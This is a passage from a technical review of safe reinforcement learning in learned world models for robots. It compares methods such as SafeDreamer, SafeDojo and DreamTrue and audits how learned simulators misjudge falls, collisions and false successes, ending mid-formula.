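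Part of the improvement may come from a better world model, since LAMBDA was built on the first version of Dreamer and SafeDreamer on the third. Huang and colleagues' tests support this, because safety violations no longer fell when they stopped training the world model to reconstruct what the robot sees.

SafeDreamer was also compared with plain DreamerV3, which trains in imagination without any safety constraint and did not drive safely in either of two simulations. In a car-racing game that assigned a safety cost of 1 to each step with a skidding wheel, DreamerV3 had a cost of 580 per episode and SafeDreamer 0.04, with a reward only 1.5% lower. On a simulated Formula One track, SafeDreamer's cost was 0.4, compared with 56 for DreamerV3, but its reward was a fifth lower.

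*World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a September 2026 survey, still presents SafeDreamer as representative of safe training in learned simulators. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that SafeDreamer learns each task separately, "incurring substantial costs with each task". "Costs" here could refer to computing as well as to collisions.

### Violations on the way to a safe policy

Latyshev and colleagues report safety violations both during and after training for SPOWL, their own world-model method, and six other methods. SPOWL uses a cautious policy as a fallback and follows a plan from the world model only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the policy's and its predicted cost is no higher. The results below are from PointGoal2, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a small robot drives to a series of goals among many obstacles. The training totals are the reported cost per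 step multiplied by the 5 million training steps.

| Method | World model | Safety constraint | Final reward | Final cost per episode | Total cost in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 27.4 | 179.0 | about 820,000 |
| SPOWL | Yes | Yes | 13.7 | 4.8 | about 140,000 |
| SafeDreamer | Yes | Yes | 5.2 | 0 | about 110,000 |
| CPO | No | Yes | 3.2 | 26.1 | about 177,000 |
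| PPO-Lagrangian, limit of 2 | No | Yes | 1.8 | 35.9 | about 199,000 |

SafeDreamer's finished policy had no violations in its test episodes, but it accumulated about 110,000 units of cost during training. That was 38% less than CPO, the better of the two constrained methods without a world model in the table. SPOWL's total was 21% below CPO's. These reductions are useful, but both methods still committed many violations outside their world models while learning. TD-MPC2, which has a world model but no constraint, had by far the highest total cost.

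A large number of safety violations during training can still be worth accepting if it produces a safer policy. TD-MPC2's finished policy, at 179 violations per episode, would match SafeDreamer's entire training total in only about 620 episodes.

Latyshev and colleagues explain that these methods can't avoid early violations because a robot needs some experience of danger to model it accurately, but would have to know where the danger is beforehand to avoid it completely. They acknowledge that SPOWL still has violations early in training, before it learns a good policy.

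*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) gives an idea of how long training can run before a learned safety constraint becomes reliable. Its method, ITES, splits a long task into nearby subgoals and checks short imagined rollouts towards each. It starts with 30,000 random steps in the environment to train both the world model and a network that recognises hazardous states. By then the network recognised only 20–30% of the hazardous states in a maze, and it took roughly 500,000 steps to become competent. Until then, the constraint can't protect the robot from hazards the network misses.

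The ITES results also show that a robot can have a low final count without completing its task. In a C-shaped maze with a cost limit of 25, a simulated four-legged "ant" trained with SafeDreamer had a cost of 13 but never reached the goal. According to Gorbov and colleagues, it stayed where it was. ITES reached the goal in 88% of episodes at a cost of 15. It had 42% fewer violations than a similar two-level method that used a Lagrange multiplier but no world model, with about the same success rate. In SPOWL's tests on another four-legged robot, CPO likewise had the lowest training total of the seven methods but a final reward of zero.

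A dangerous policy can also meet a safety limit if the limit is generous. In a harder, W-shaped maze, the ant was allowed 200 steps too close to a wall per episode. ITES met this limit with an average of 183 such steps, more than a third of the 500-step maximum episode length.

A system can avoid new violations during training by skipping live practice, as Dreamer 4 did. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, train a world model on old recordings and let a person drive in it. The driver deliberately goes onto the grass and hits other cars, which harms nobody. A person then compares pairs of clips of the drives and says which is better and whether safety was the reason. A network learns a reward from the answers, giving more weight to choices made for safety, and the system uses that reward to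 plan.

Kazantzidis and colleagues say the recordings used to train a world model should include past failures or staged ones, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers, because a model with no failures in its data has little basis for predicting them. Their own recordings came from a car-racing game, which also stood in for the real world in their tests.

### SafeDojo's policy updates inside a video model

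*SafeDojo*, from June 2026, applied constrained training in imagination to a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters. All updates to this policy happen inside a video world model with 14 billion parameters, which predicts eight frames for every eight movements the policy proposes.

The collision predictor is much smaller than the network that assesses success. It uses the model's internal summary of the current scene and the next eight movements, so it can estimate the chance of contact before the model generates any frames. Performance dropped when the team based both assessments on predicted future states alone. Adding those states to the usual inputs raised safe success slightly but lowered task success, which the team attributes to accumulated prediction errors.

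The main test was SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated Franka robot arm carries out 16 household tasks, such as moving a bowl from a stove to a plate, with an obstacle nearby. The obstacle is close to the object the arm has to handle at Level I, and farther away but in the arm's path at Level II. All methods were trained only on Level I, so Level II tests them on layouts that were not in the training data.

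The safe-success rate is the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task without any collision. On Level I, SafeDojo reached 53.25%, compared with 45.00% for the best rival, SafeVLA, which trains with a safety constraint but no world model. On Level II, which uses unseen layouts, SafeDojo reached 49.62% and SafeVLA 49.50%. The results for individual tasks are all in steps of 2 percentage points, which is consistent with 50 attempts per task. If so, SafeDojo's lead on Level II was one additional safe success in 800 attempts.

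The Level I gains were also uneven. Training raised safe success from 22.5% to 51.5% on tasks that vary where the object starts, but it stayed at 34% on the long tasks, which require two placements in a row. This fits the theory that errors build up over a rollout, and the collision predictor was also least accurate on the long tasks.

The team removed components one at a time on a single Level I task to see which mattered. Without the collision predictor, safe success fell from 48% to 38%. With the multiplier fixed, it fell only to 46%, while task success rose from 60% to 68%. The starting weight made a larger difference than either. Safe success was 38% with a weight of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and at the chosen setting the predicted cost ended at 0.101, against a budget of 0.2. At that cost the weight changes by only 0.005 per update,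 so the hand-picked starting value determined much of what automatic adjustment was meant to set.

In the same task, the budget limited the average contact probability over the riskiest steps. The learned model predicted a value about half of what the budget allowed, yet the finished policy collided in 28% of its attempts in the test simulator. The two figures measure different things, but the prediction alone would have given an engineer little warning of the collision rate. *SafeDojo* cautions that staying within the predicted budget does not establish that the policy meets the original safety constraint in deployment.

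### Imagination or constraint

SafeDojo differs from ordinary training in two ways, the world model and the safety constraint. Three of its rivals help to separate them. WMPO trains in a world model with no safety constraint, SafeVLA has a constraint and no world model, and PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, has neither. All four began from the same policy and made the same number of updates. The Level I averages over the 16 tasks were:

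| Method | World model | Safety constraint | Task success | Attempts without a collision | Safe success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | No | No | 54.1% | 61.4% | 39.9% |
| WMPO | Yes | No | 60.6% | 64.4% | 44.9% |
| SafeVLA | No | Yes | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | Yes | Yes | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the constraint raised the share of collision-free attempts by 8 to 10 percentage points, with or without a world model. Adding the world model raised that share by 1.5 to 3 points and task success by 6 to 10 points. So the constraint accounted for most of the reduction in collisions, while the world model mainly helped the arm finish its tasks. SafeDojo led SafeVLA by 8 points in safe success but by only 1.5 points in avoiding collisions. On Level II, SafeVLA had a higher share of collision-free attempts (75.9%) than SafeDojo (73.8%).

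The comparison is imperfect because the four methods also differ in other training details. WoVR, a second world-model method without a constraint, did worse than WMPO, and its safe-success rate of 37.6% was below the starting policy's 39%. But the pattern matches the earlier results for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which had good world models, high rewards and many violations.

AEGIS, a safety filter added to the starting policy, had the fewest collisions. It avoided contact in 81.5% of attempts but completed only 32% of tasks. That trade-off might be better for a robot among people, though AEGIS would rank last by safe success.

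### Collisions from a hand-built simulator

The world model's clearest safety benefit in these tests came during training. SafeVLA learned by acting in the simulator, and one of its policies made 4,282 unsafe attempts while training on a group of four tasks. For the same group, SafeDojo used 750 recorded collisions, 82% fewer, and added none during its policy updates.

The other three groups also needed 750 recorded collisions each, bringing the total to 3,000. All of them came from the hand-built simulator behind SafeLIBERO. A team that wanted to learn about contact from physical recordings would have to find or cause that many accidents. Because SafeDojo relied on a hand-built simulator for its collisions, it can't show that a learned model could replace such a simulator.

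The final tests also used the same simulator. A high score on SafeLIBERO therefore means only that a policy trained in a learned copy of the simulator works in the original. Safety-Gymnasium and the racing game have the same limitation. If the simulator models a soft package as rigid, the recordings, the world model and the final test will all contain the same mistake, so no benchmark score will reveal it.

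The benchmarks also define harm in advance. In SafeLIBERO, harm is contact with the designated obstacle, so an arm that drops the bowl fails the task but commits no safety violation. SafeDojo's collision labels record whether contact happened but not how hard it was, so a light brush counts the same as a blow. A constraint can reduce only the events it counts. These tests can't show how a policy would handle a danger nobody listed, such as a child reaching for the object the arm is about to lift.

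### Five tasks on a real arm

*SafeDojo* also tested the methods on physical Franka arms in five tabletop tasks, including putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. Each task had a box placed in the way, and each method had 10 attempts per task.

SafeDojo completed 76% of its attempts and had the highest rate of safe success, completing 70% (35 of 50) without touching the box. SafeVLA had the second-highest safe-success rate, at 36%. WoVR completed 66% of its attempts but only 22% safely, and WMPO completed 52% but only 18% safely. The starting policy's safe-success rate was 10%. As in simulation, the policies trained in world models without a constraint often completed the task but did poorly at avoiding the obstacle.

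The result is encouraging because the robot-specific data contained no collisions, so what the system had learned about contact in simulation apparently helped it around a real box. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a lead of 35 safe successes to 18, but it is unclear why the gap was so much wider than in simulation.

With only 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for SafeDojo's 70% safe success rate runs from about 56% to 81%. The results for single tasks, with 10 attempts each, are much less certain. The team reports only task success and safe success, so the 12 failed attempts may include further collisions. Even no collisions in 50 attempts would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%, which would be far too high for an arm working next to people.

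## Audits of how learned simulators misjudge failure

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player in a learned copy of a shooting game, where it had to dodge fireballs that monsters threw from across a room. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the game. In the most predictable version of the copy, the player averaged 2,086. In the actual game, the same player died within seconds, averaging 193, slightly below the 210 averaged by a player that moved at random.

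The player had learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters in the learned simulator from firing. If a fireball started to form, the player could make it disappear by moving the right way. In the actual game, the monsters fired however the player moved. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, describes the player as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the copy less predictable. Their model assigns probabilities to many possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. At a low temperature, the copied monsters hardly ever fired. At a higher temperature, they fired at unpredictable moments, so a movement that prevented one fireball did not reliably prevent the next. At a temperature of 1.15, the player's average fell to 918 in the copy but rose to 1,092 in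 the actual game. According to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), a second paper on the same work, the copy did not maintain the correct number of monsters, so the actual game was easier for a player that could cope with the copy.

More randomness did not always help, and at a temperature of 1.30 the average score in the actual game dropped to 753. Scores in the copy could not be used to choose the best setting, because the highest one came from the setting that did worst in the actual game. Ha and Schmidhuber could compare settings in the actual game because dying there harms nobody. Doing the same with a robot would mean running policies that might be dangerous.

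### Recordings without a fall

A robot's world model can lack falls and collisions, much as the copied game lacked fireballs, especially if its training recordings contain none. A November 2026 audit found this in the Robotic World Model, a simulator for the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's motion 50 times a second from its recent movements and the commands sent to its joints. The simulator's developers have trained walking policies in such a model and moved them to a real robot.

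Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the network, confirmed that it matched the released code exactly, and trained it on the only recording the developers had published. The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, and the robot never falls in it. Singh then trained policies in three of the rebuilt simulators and tested them on a hand-built model of the robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo.

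The policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside the rebuilt simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics simulator. Their imagined rewards were high, between 3.79 and 5.13. A policy trained in the developers' own released model had an imagined reward of only 2.07, but it fell in just 10% of its physics episodes.

The Robotic World Model uses a separate network to predict when an episode ends in a fall, and that network can't learn to predict falls from a recording that contains none. Even when Singh supplied the true motion leading up to a fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted a fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' own policy.

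The rebuilt simulators were trained on about 0.13% as much data as the developers report using, so they don't fairly represent the released model. But the released model missed falls too. In the same test, it predicted none of the eight falls by the policy trained in it.

A larger recording would not necessarily fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that a dataset can include a scene many times and still contain few outcomes of a particular action there. The data coverage studies they review do not show whether any particular dataset covers rare hazards.

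Singh added 6 million steps of data from the physics simulator to include more failures. A quarter of the steps came from earlier policies, many of which fell often. The resulting simulators erred in the other direction, predicting too many falls. The developers' policy fell in 1 of 80 physics episodes but in 15.5% of episodes in the simulator trained on all the new data. A policy trained in that simulator learned to end each episode immediately, because the penalty for uncertainty outweighed any reward it could get by walking. Over 2,000 updates, its imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

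Singh attributes part of this result to mistakes in training the new simulators, which scaled the robot's measurements wrongly and used only about a tenth of the data. The result therefore doesn't show that recorded failures are useless. But a simulator that predicts too many falls can also ruin a policy, so engineers need to check for both too many and too few.

### Disagreement ranks errors but understates their size

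Like MOPO, a later version of the Robotic World Model penalises uncertainty. It bases the penalty on ensemble disagreement, measured as the spread among the predictions of five output networks.

Singh found that this spread ranks errors well but understates their size. After 100 predicted steps, which is two seconds of motion and the length of a training rollout, the spread's rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. If the spread were an accurate standard deviation, about 68% of outcomes would lie within one spread of the prediction, but only 4.6% did.

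The shortfall also grew along the rollout. To cover 68% of outcomes, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 after one step, 31 after 100 steps and 42 after 368. An engineer can correct a constant shortfall by giving the penalty more weight, but no single weight works when the shortfall grows. A weight that is right for the first step makes the penalty at step 100 only about a fifth of what it should be.

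Part of the reason is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters, so they also share many mistakes. The program also feeds all five the same averaged prediction at every step, which stops their differences from building up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%.

Rescaling the spread separately for each horizon worked better and brought coverage to within ten percentage points of 68%. At 100 steps, however, a range that should have contained 95% of outcomes contained 84%, so large errors were more common than predicted. Large errors matter most for safety, because an average-sized error in a joint angle seldom makes a robot fall. The released model may also have been trained on the recordings Singh used for this test, in which case its errors on new motion could be larger.

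### More accurate simulators, worse policies

An engineer who adapts a released world model to a new site would normally train it further on local data and check that its predictions improve. Singh trained the released model further on motion from the physics simulator and tested 18 copies with different amounts and kinds of extra training. All 18 predicted the simulator better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies.

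A copy counted as failing if most of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15 for following walking commands. The developers' policy scores 0.942 on this measure, and standing still scores 0.069. Of the 27 failed policies, 21 fell in more than half of their episodes. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to ruin a copy. The three copies with the lowest short-range error all failed.

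Errors in longer predictions explain some of this. Only 2 of the 18 copies were better than the original at 100 steps. In another of Singh's tests, rebuilt models with 30% of their weights removed kept 90% of their skill one step ahead but only 39% after two seconds. But a longer accuracy test would not have caught every bad simulator. Singh trained one from scratch that was more accurate than the released model at 1, 8 and 100 steps, yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes inside it and in none inside the released model.

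Singh does not know why better predictions were associated with worse policies. One likely contributor is that engineers measure accuracy on recorded movements, but a policy in training tries movements outside those recordings. Singh preregistered several tests of whether prediction accuracy and related checks could identify the good simulators, and the main tests were inconclusive.

The most useful check was to take a policy already known to walk, run it inside each simulator, and see whether it still walked. Across the released model and its 18 copies, the results had correlations of about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked. But the check may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the original, and a team building its first simulator for a new robot may have no policy already known to walk.

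Counting only falls would also have misled an engineer. Two badly damaged versions of the released model produced policies that never fell in the physics simulator, because they stood still whatever the command, like the "ant" in the maze tests.

The audit has a single author, Singh, and covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. The recording was simulated, Singh built the physics model, and no policy ran on hardware. The policies were also undertrained, because the work ran on a 2017 laptop. Two later policies from the released model fell in 37% of their episodes, so the fall rates are weak evidence of what a well-equipped team would achieve. The gap between falls in the learned model and falls in the physics model is stronger evidence, because it compares the same policies in both models.

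### How, where and when a policy fails

A robot arm can fail in many ways, and a world model may predict the arm's overall success rate correctly while showing the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven video world models for this problem. It ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in each world model and in a reference environment, then compared the failures. The policies reacted to the images they received in both settings, so an early error in the generated video could change a policy's later movements.

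The benchmark's main results come from RoboTwin, a hand-built simulator of a two-armed robot, in which each of five policies made 50 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The benchmark also includes a second simulator and two tasks on a real G1 humanoid robot.

Experts sorted the failed attempts by cause into planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution failures, such as dropping the right one. Across the seven models, the average error in how often each type occurred ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. If a policy had execution failures in 40% of attempts, even an error of 15.9 points would put the model's figure at about 24% or 56%. When Zhang and colleagues reran the reference simulator, its results differed from the first run by 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the models' error.

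The models were worse at predicting the stage at which a policy fails. In one task, a policy had to arrange blocks by size. In the reference simulator, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of attempts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on DreamDojo would try to improve placing instead of grasping, which was the main fault.

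Across policies, the correlation between predicted and actual failure stages ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, while repeat runs of the reference simulator reached 0.90. The model with the best correlation for overall success (0.60) had a correlation of only 0.05 for failure stages. A model that is somewhat useful for comparing policies can therefore be almost no help in finding their faults.

The boundary test examined small changes to a scene that make a policy start failing. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized an object in small steps and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring scenes whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then ran all seven models on every pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the model understated the difference in success rate.

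In one pair of scenes, turning a bottle a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Models often got the direction of the change wrong in other pairs too. The best model for each kind of change correctly identified the less reliable scene in 69% of pairs for position, 59% for orientation and 76% for size.

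The 95.2% figure needs some care because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with sharp changes, and a model that guessed success rates at random would also have understated most of them. The test also can't show whether a model predicts sharp changes where none exist. But the changes were real, since repeat runs of the reference simulator reproduced them to within 2 points on average. These cases are the important ones for a safety engineer because they mark the conditions in which a robot should slow down or stop.

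*WorldFailBench* counts unfinished tasks as failures, though many of them harm nobody. A robot that drops a mug and one that never reaches it both fail, but only the first might break something. The benchmark shows that these models diagnose failure poorly, but it doesn't measure how badly they would misjudge injuries or damage.

### Successes that never happened

Video models also tend to show success where the robot would have failed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, trace this to training recordings that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. These recordings show many objects rising after the gripper closes and few staying on the table, so a model trained on them may show an object rising even when the gripper has missed it.

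Such errors make a policy look more reliable than it is in an evaluation. They also reward the policy for missing during training. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits this observation to WoVR, the world-model method that completed many tasks in *SafeDojo*'s tests but often hit the obstacle. WoVR starts rollouts from key moments in a task so that errors have less time to build up. It also updates the world model along with the policy.

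Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to reduce the reward for unreliable video. They train a network to give every eight generated frames a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, based on how far similar predictions differed from real recordings. The policy then receives

R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the reduction.

The score worked well in a small test. People labelled 50 short clips, 18 of them as hallucinated. The network scored a hallucinated clip higher than a faithful one about 94% of the time. A standard measure of image quality did worse than chance, so engineers can't spot these errors by looking for blurred or distorted pictures.

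In the main experiments α was 0.3, so even an imagined success with the worst possible score kept 70% of its reward. A correctly predicted failure earned little or nothing, so the policy could still learn to prefer the false success.

*HaWMPO* averaged 63.7% task success across three groups of simulated household tasks, compared with 60.9% for a version of WoVR that did not update its world model. Its success rate was 8 points higher in one group, 2.6 points higher in another, and 2.4 points lower in the third. Raising α to 1 brought the third group to 66.2%, above WoVR's 64.0%, but the stronger setting did not suit the other two. An engineer would have to find the right value by testing policies outside the world model.

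Chen and colleagues also ran 40 attempts per method on a real G1 robot, which had to put a tissue in a box or headphones on a stand. The robot succeeded 32 times with HaWMPO, 29 with WoVR and 27 with the starting policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The team did not report collisions or damage.

*DreamTrue* corrects the world model instead of the reward. Li and colleagues take a recorded movement, change its end point so that the gripper may miss, and have the model generate a video of the result. No recording shows what should have happened, so a separate network detects visible faults, such as an object that rises without being held. The researchers then train the model further to favour videos with fewer faults. In a test on 160 altered movements, human judges who did not know which model had made each video found faulty interactions in 48.12% of those made before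 this training and 6.25% of those made after it.

That is a large improvement, but a video can obey physics and still show the wrong outcome. For example, a video of a gripper holding a wet glass and a video of the glass slipping can both look plausible. GE-Sim 2.0, another team's model, had faulty interactions in only 7.5% of its videos in the same test. But in *WorldFailBench*, on a different robot, its frequencies of failure types were still off by 18.4 points.

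Li and colleagues also checked whether *DreamTrue* predicts success rates correctly. Four policies made 240 attempts at three RoboTwin tasks, and the world models generated videos of the same movements. *DreamTrue*'s predicted success rates were off by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for Ctrl-World, an existing model. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra training, because the models also differ in other ways, such as *DreamTrue*'s more accurate camera positions.

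For safety, false successes matter more than the overall success rate. Of the 144 attempts that failed, Ctrl-World showed 26 as successes and *DreamTrue* showed 12. *DreamTrue* also showed 11 successes as failures, so the two kinds of error almost cancelled out and its overall success rate was only 0.42 points too high. But about one in eight of the successes it showed was actually a failure.

This test was also easier than *WorldFailBench*. The models replayed movements that the policies had already made, so no policy had to react to a generated image. The correlation was also calculated across tasks of different difficulty, while *WorldFailBench* compared policies on the same task. Ctrl-World's success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual ones in Li and colleagues' test but 0.17 in *WorldFailBench*, so an engineer who read only the higher figure would trust the model far too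 much.

Neither test trained a policy inside the models it examined. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* warns that a learned simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for training them. The 12 false successes in *DreamTrue* came from policies that were not trained to exploit the model's errors. Training a policy inside the model would reward false successes, so it could produce more of them.

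### Deliberate corruption

People who tamper with training data or sensor inputs could cause similar errors on purpose. Wang and colleagues review experiments in which corrupted training data made a driving model leave a visible object out of its forecast, and others in which altered inputs led to collisions in simulation. One team used real objects and sensors to mislead a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, which changed the planned response but did not cause a crash. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, found that a small disturbance to the input grew inside one simple world model but not inside another with built-in randomness, so the danger depends on the design. Parmar's accounts of serious harm are illustrative scenarios. The experiments make physical harm from such attacks plausible, but their most direct evidence of it is collisions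 in simulation.

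## Trials on physical robots and machines

Since 2022, research teams have used world models to train walking robots, robot arms and the controller of a fusion device, and have tested them on real hardware. These trials are the most direct evidence of how much real practice a world model can save. Whether that saving also reduces harm depends on how much practice another method would have needed and how often something went wrong along the way. The teams usually report the practice saved carefully, but they hardly report what went wrong.

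### Robots that practised on hardware

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained four robots in the real world, with no simulator or human demonstrations. Each robot kept acting and logging data while its policy trained on 16-step rollouts imagined by the world model. The robots still made their early mistakes on hardware, so the world model could reduce the number of those mistakes but not eliminate them.

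A four-legged Unitree A1 robot started on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. Researchers then repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole. Within 10 minutes of further training, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones.

The robot fell many times during training. Wu and colleagues mark on a training graph when it fell onto its back, but they give no total and compare methods by reward. They fitted the robot with a printed protective shell, filtered out abrupt motor commands, and moved it by hand whenever it reached the end of the training area.

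They also trained the A1 with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method without a world model. With the same small amount of data, the robot learned to roll over but never stood up, and people had to free its locked legs. This comparison doesn't show how long SAC would have needed to learn to walk. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022), cited in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, reports that a faster method without a world model produced walking after 20 minutes of training. The set-ups differed, but the result makes it hard to say how much practice the world model saved.

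The evidence from the two robot arms is stronger. After 8 hours, a UR5 arm learned to move 2.5 balls a minute between two bins, approaching the speed of people who operated the arm with a joystick. A cheaper XArm reached 3.1 objects a minute after 10 hours. The methods without a world model learned only to pick up an object and drop it back into the same bin. The fourth robot, a small wheeled one, learned to drive to a fixed goal in 2 hours, but a method without a world model did about as well.

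The XArm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when the morning sun cast sharp shadows across the scene. It recovered after about 5 more hours of practice. In the laboratory, this meant some dropped objects, but a robot working near people would have spent those hours acting on a policy that no longer worked.

Wu and colleagues warn that many hours of learning wear out a robot and may require repairs. *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World* (2023) reports that world-model methods still need hours or days of interaction to learn a skill. Its method therefore trains the model on existing recordings from a real robot before the robot starts to practise.

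### Keeping beginners off the hardware

In *Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) never ran untrained policies on the hardware. They first trained their world model for the ANYmal D, which Singh later audited, on 6 million steps from a hand-built simulator, or about 33 hours of robot time at 50 steps a second. A policy then learned inside this model to walk at a commanded speed, while a single simulated robot supplied fresh data to keep the model accurate.

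The finished policies ran on a real ANYmal D and a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, and they stayed upright after unexpected impacts. On hardware they scored 0.90 for following speed commands, the same score as a conventional policy trained on 250 million simulator steps without a world model.

The world model cut the number of simulator steps about fortyfold. But neither policy practised on a real robot before its test, so the learned model prevented no real falls during training. Training also took longer, at 55 minutes in total compared with 10 for the conventional policy.

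Li, Krause and Hutter also counted failures, which few others did. While the policy was learning, it often exploited small errors in the model, and the simulated robot then collided with something or fell, on average more than 20 times per training run. They judged that so many failures would damage a real robot, so they did not let the policy learn on one. A large robot would also need a separate policy for getting up after each fall, and sensors for contact forces, which the simulator provides directly.

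An hour of falling during training, as in DayDreamer, may be acceptable for a small robot in a protective shell but not for a heavier one. The number of real trials a method needs is a poor measure of harm without a description of what a failed trial does to that particular machine.

### An hour of real walking

RWM-U, the offline successor by the same team, adds the penalty for ensemble disagreement that Singh examined. The team mixed simulated and real recordings in different proportions, always 1 million steps in total, and tested the resulting policies on a real ANYmal D:

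| Simulated steps | Real steps | Score on the real robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 |

The policy that made the real recordings scored 0.79, and a conventional policy from a carefully tuned simulator scored 0.88. The best mixture beat both, though its lead over the conventional policy was about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. It used 200,000 real steps, which is roughly an hour of walking. (The team describes collecting only that hour, so the origin of the additional real steps in the last two rows is unclear.)

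Collecting the hour of data was fairly safe because a competent policy was in control and a computer checked each random speed command before the robot received it. If a command would have taken the robot outside a virtual fence, the computer drew another. After several failed draws, it sent the robot back towards the centre.

These precautions also kept failures out of the data. When real steps replaced more of the simulated ones, the score fell and the robot failed more often. The team attributes this to a lack of "informative but risky behaviors" in the real recordings. Those recordings also lack the simulator's exact contact labels, which the reward calculation uses, so the missing failures may not be the only cause. The policy that worked best on the real robot got most of its experience, including its experience of falling, from a hand-built simulator.

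How well the robot walked depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. At 0.2, the policy earned high rewards inside the world model, but the physical robot walked unsteadily and collided often. At 1.0 it walked well, and at 2.0 it stood still or shuffled. The team doesn't report how often the robot fell at each setting, so the benefit of the penalty is visible but not quantified.

Scores inside the model could not show which value was best, as with the temperature setting in Ha and Schmidhuber's game. Singh found that the disagreement understates errors by an amount that grows along the rollout. This suggests that one robot's setting may not suit another.

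RWM-U also shows why the amount of imagined practice is a poor measure of avoided danger. Each policy update uses 100 steps from each of 4,096 imagined robots, and training can last 2,500 updates. That comes to about a billion steps, or 237 days of continuous walking. No laboratory would have let a physical robot keep falling for that long, so the total overstates how many falls the world model prevented.

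### Arms that learn from their own failures

Vision-language-action models usually learn by imitating people, and a policy trained only on successful demonstrations may fail to recover from a mistake. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a video world model to let such a policy practise recovering.

A Mobile ALOHA robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance. Its starting policy imitated 200 human demonstrations. The robot then made 128 attempts of its own, which the researchers used to adapt the world model to this robot and task. After that, the policy improved using only attempts simulated in the world model, and a separate network labelled each one a success or failure.

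The starting policy succeeded in 16 of 30 test attempts (53%) and the WMPO policy in 21 of 30 (70%). DPO, which learned from the same recordings without a world model, succeeded in 18 of 30 (60%). With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 70% for the starting policy and from about 52% to 83% for WMPO, so the gain could be due to chance.

The team's simulated tests are better evidence that WMPO needs fewer attempts, because they varied the number of attempts. They used a hand-built simulator that stood in for reality, with four tasks such as stacking blocks. With 128 attempts outside the world model, WMPO averaged 47.1% success. With 1,280 attempts, ten times as many, DPO averaged 42.4% and a method that learned directly from each new attempt averaged 37.1%. WMPO's advantage came from two of the four tasks, and DPO with 1,280 attempts was slightly ahead on the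 other two.

The 128 attempts were necessary because the world model needed examples of the policy failing. Its general training data consisted mainly of successful robot recordings, and Zhu and colleagues found that without the policy's own attempts the model simulated failures inaccurately. If the starting policy did as well during data collection as it did in the test, about 60 of the 128 attempts on the real robot failed. In each failure, the robot only pushed a piece against a stick. For a robot that carries hot liquids or works beside a person, the same method would require dozens of failures that would be too dangerous to stage.

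Some of what the WMPO policy learned may make it gentler. In simulation, when the square piece hit the stick off-centre, the starting policy kept pushing until time ran out, while the WMPO policy lifted the piece, realigned it and tried again. But it learned this because getting stuck counted as failure, and its reward didn't measure force or contact. In SafeDojo's trial on real arms, WMPO usually touched the box in its way when it completed a task.

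### Adding a safety limit on the arm

*FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) builds the safety limit into training. It adapts SafeDreamer to avoid the many safety violations that SafeDreamer commits as it trains. FOSP first trains the world model and a cautious policy on recordings, and only then lets a real Franka arm practise in a new layout.

It judges the danger of a state s by the chance that a rollout from there will contain any violation:

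u(s) = E[max over t of 1{sₜ is unsafe}].

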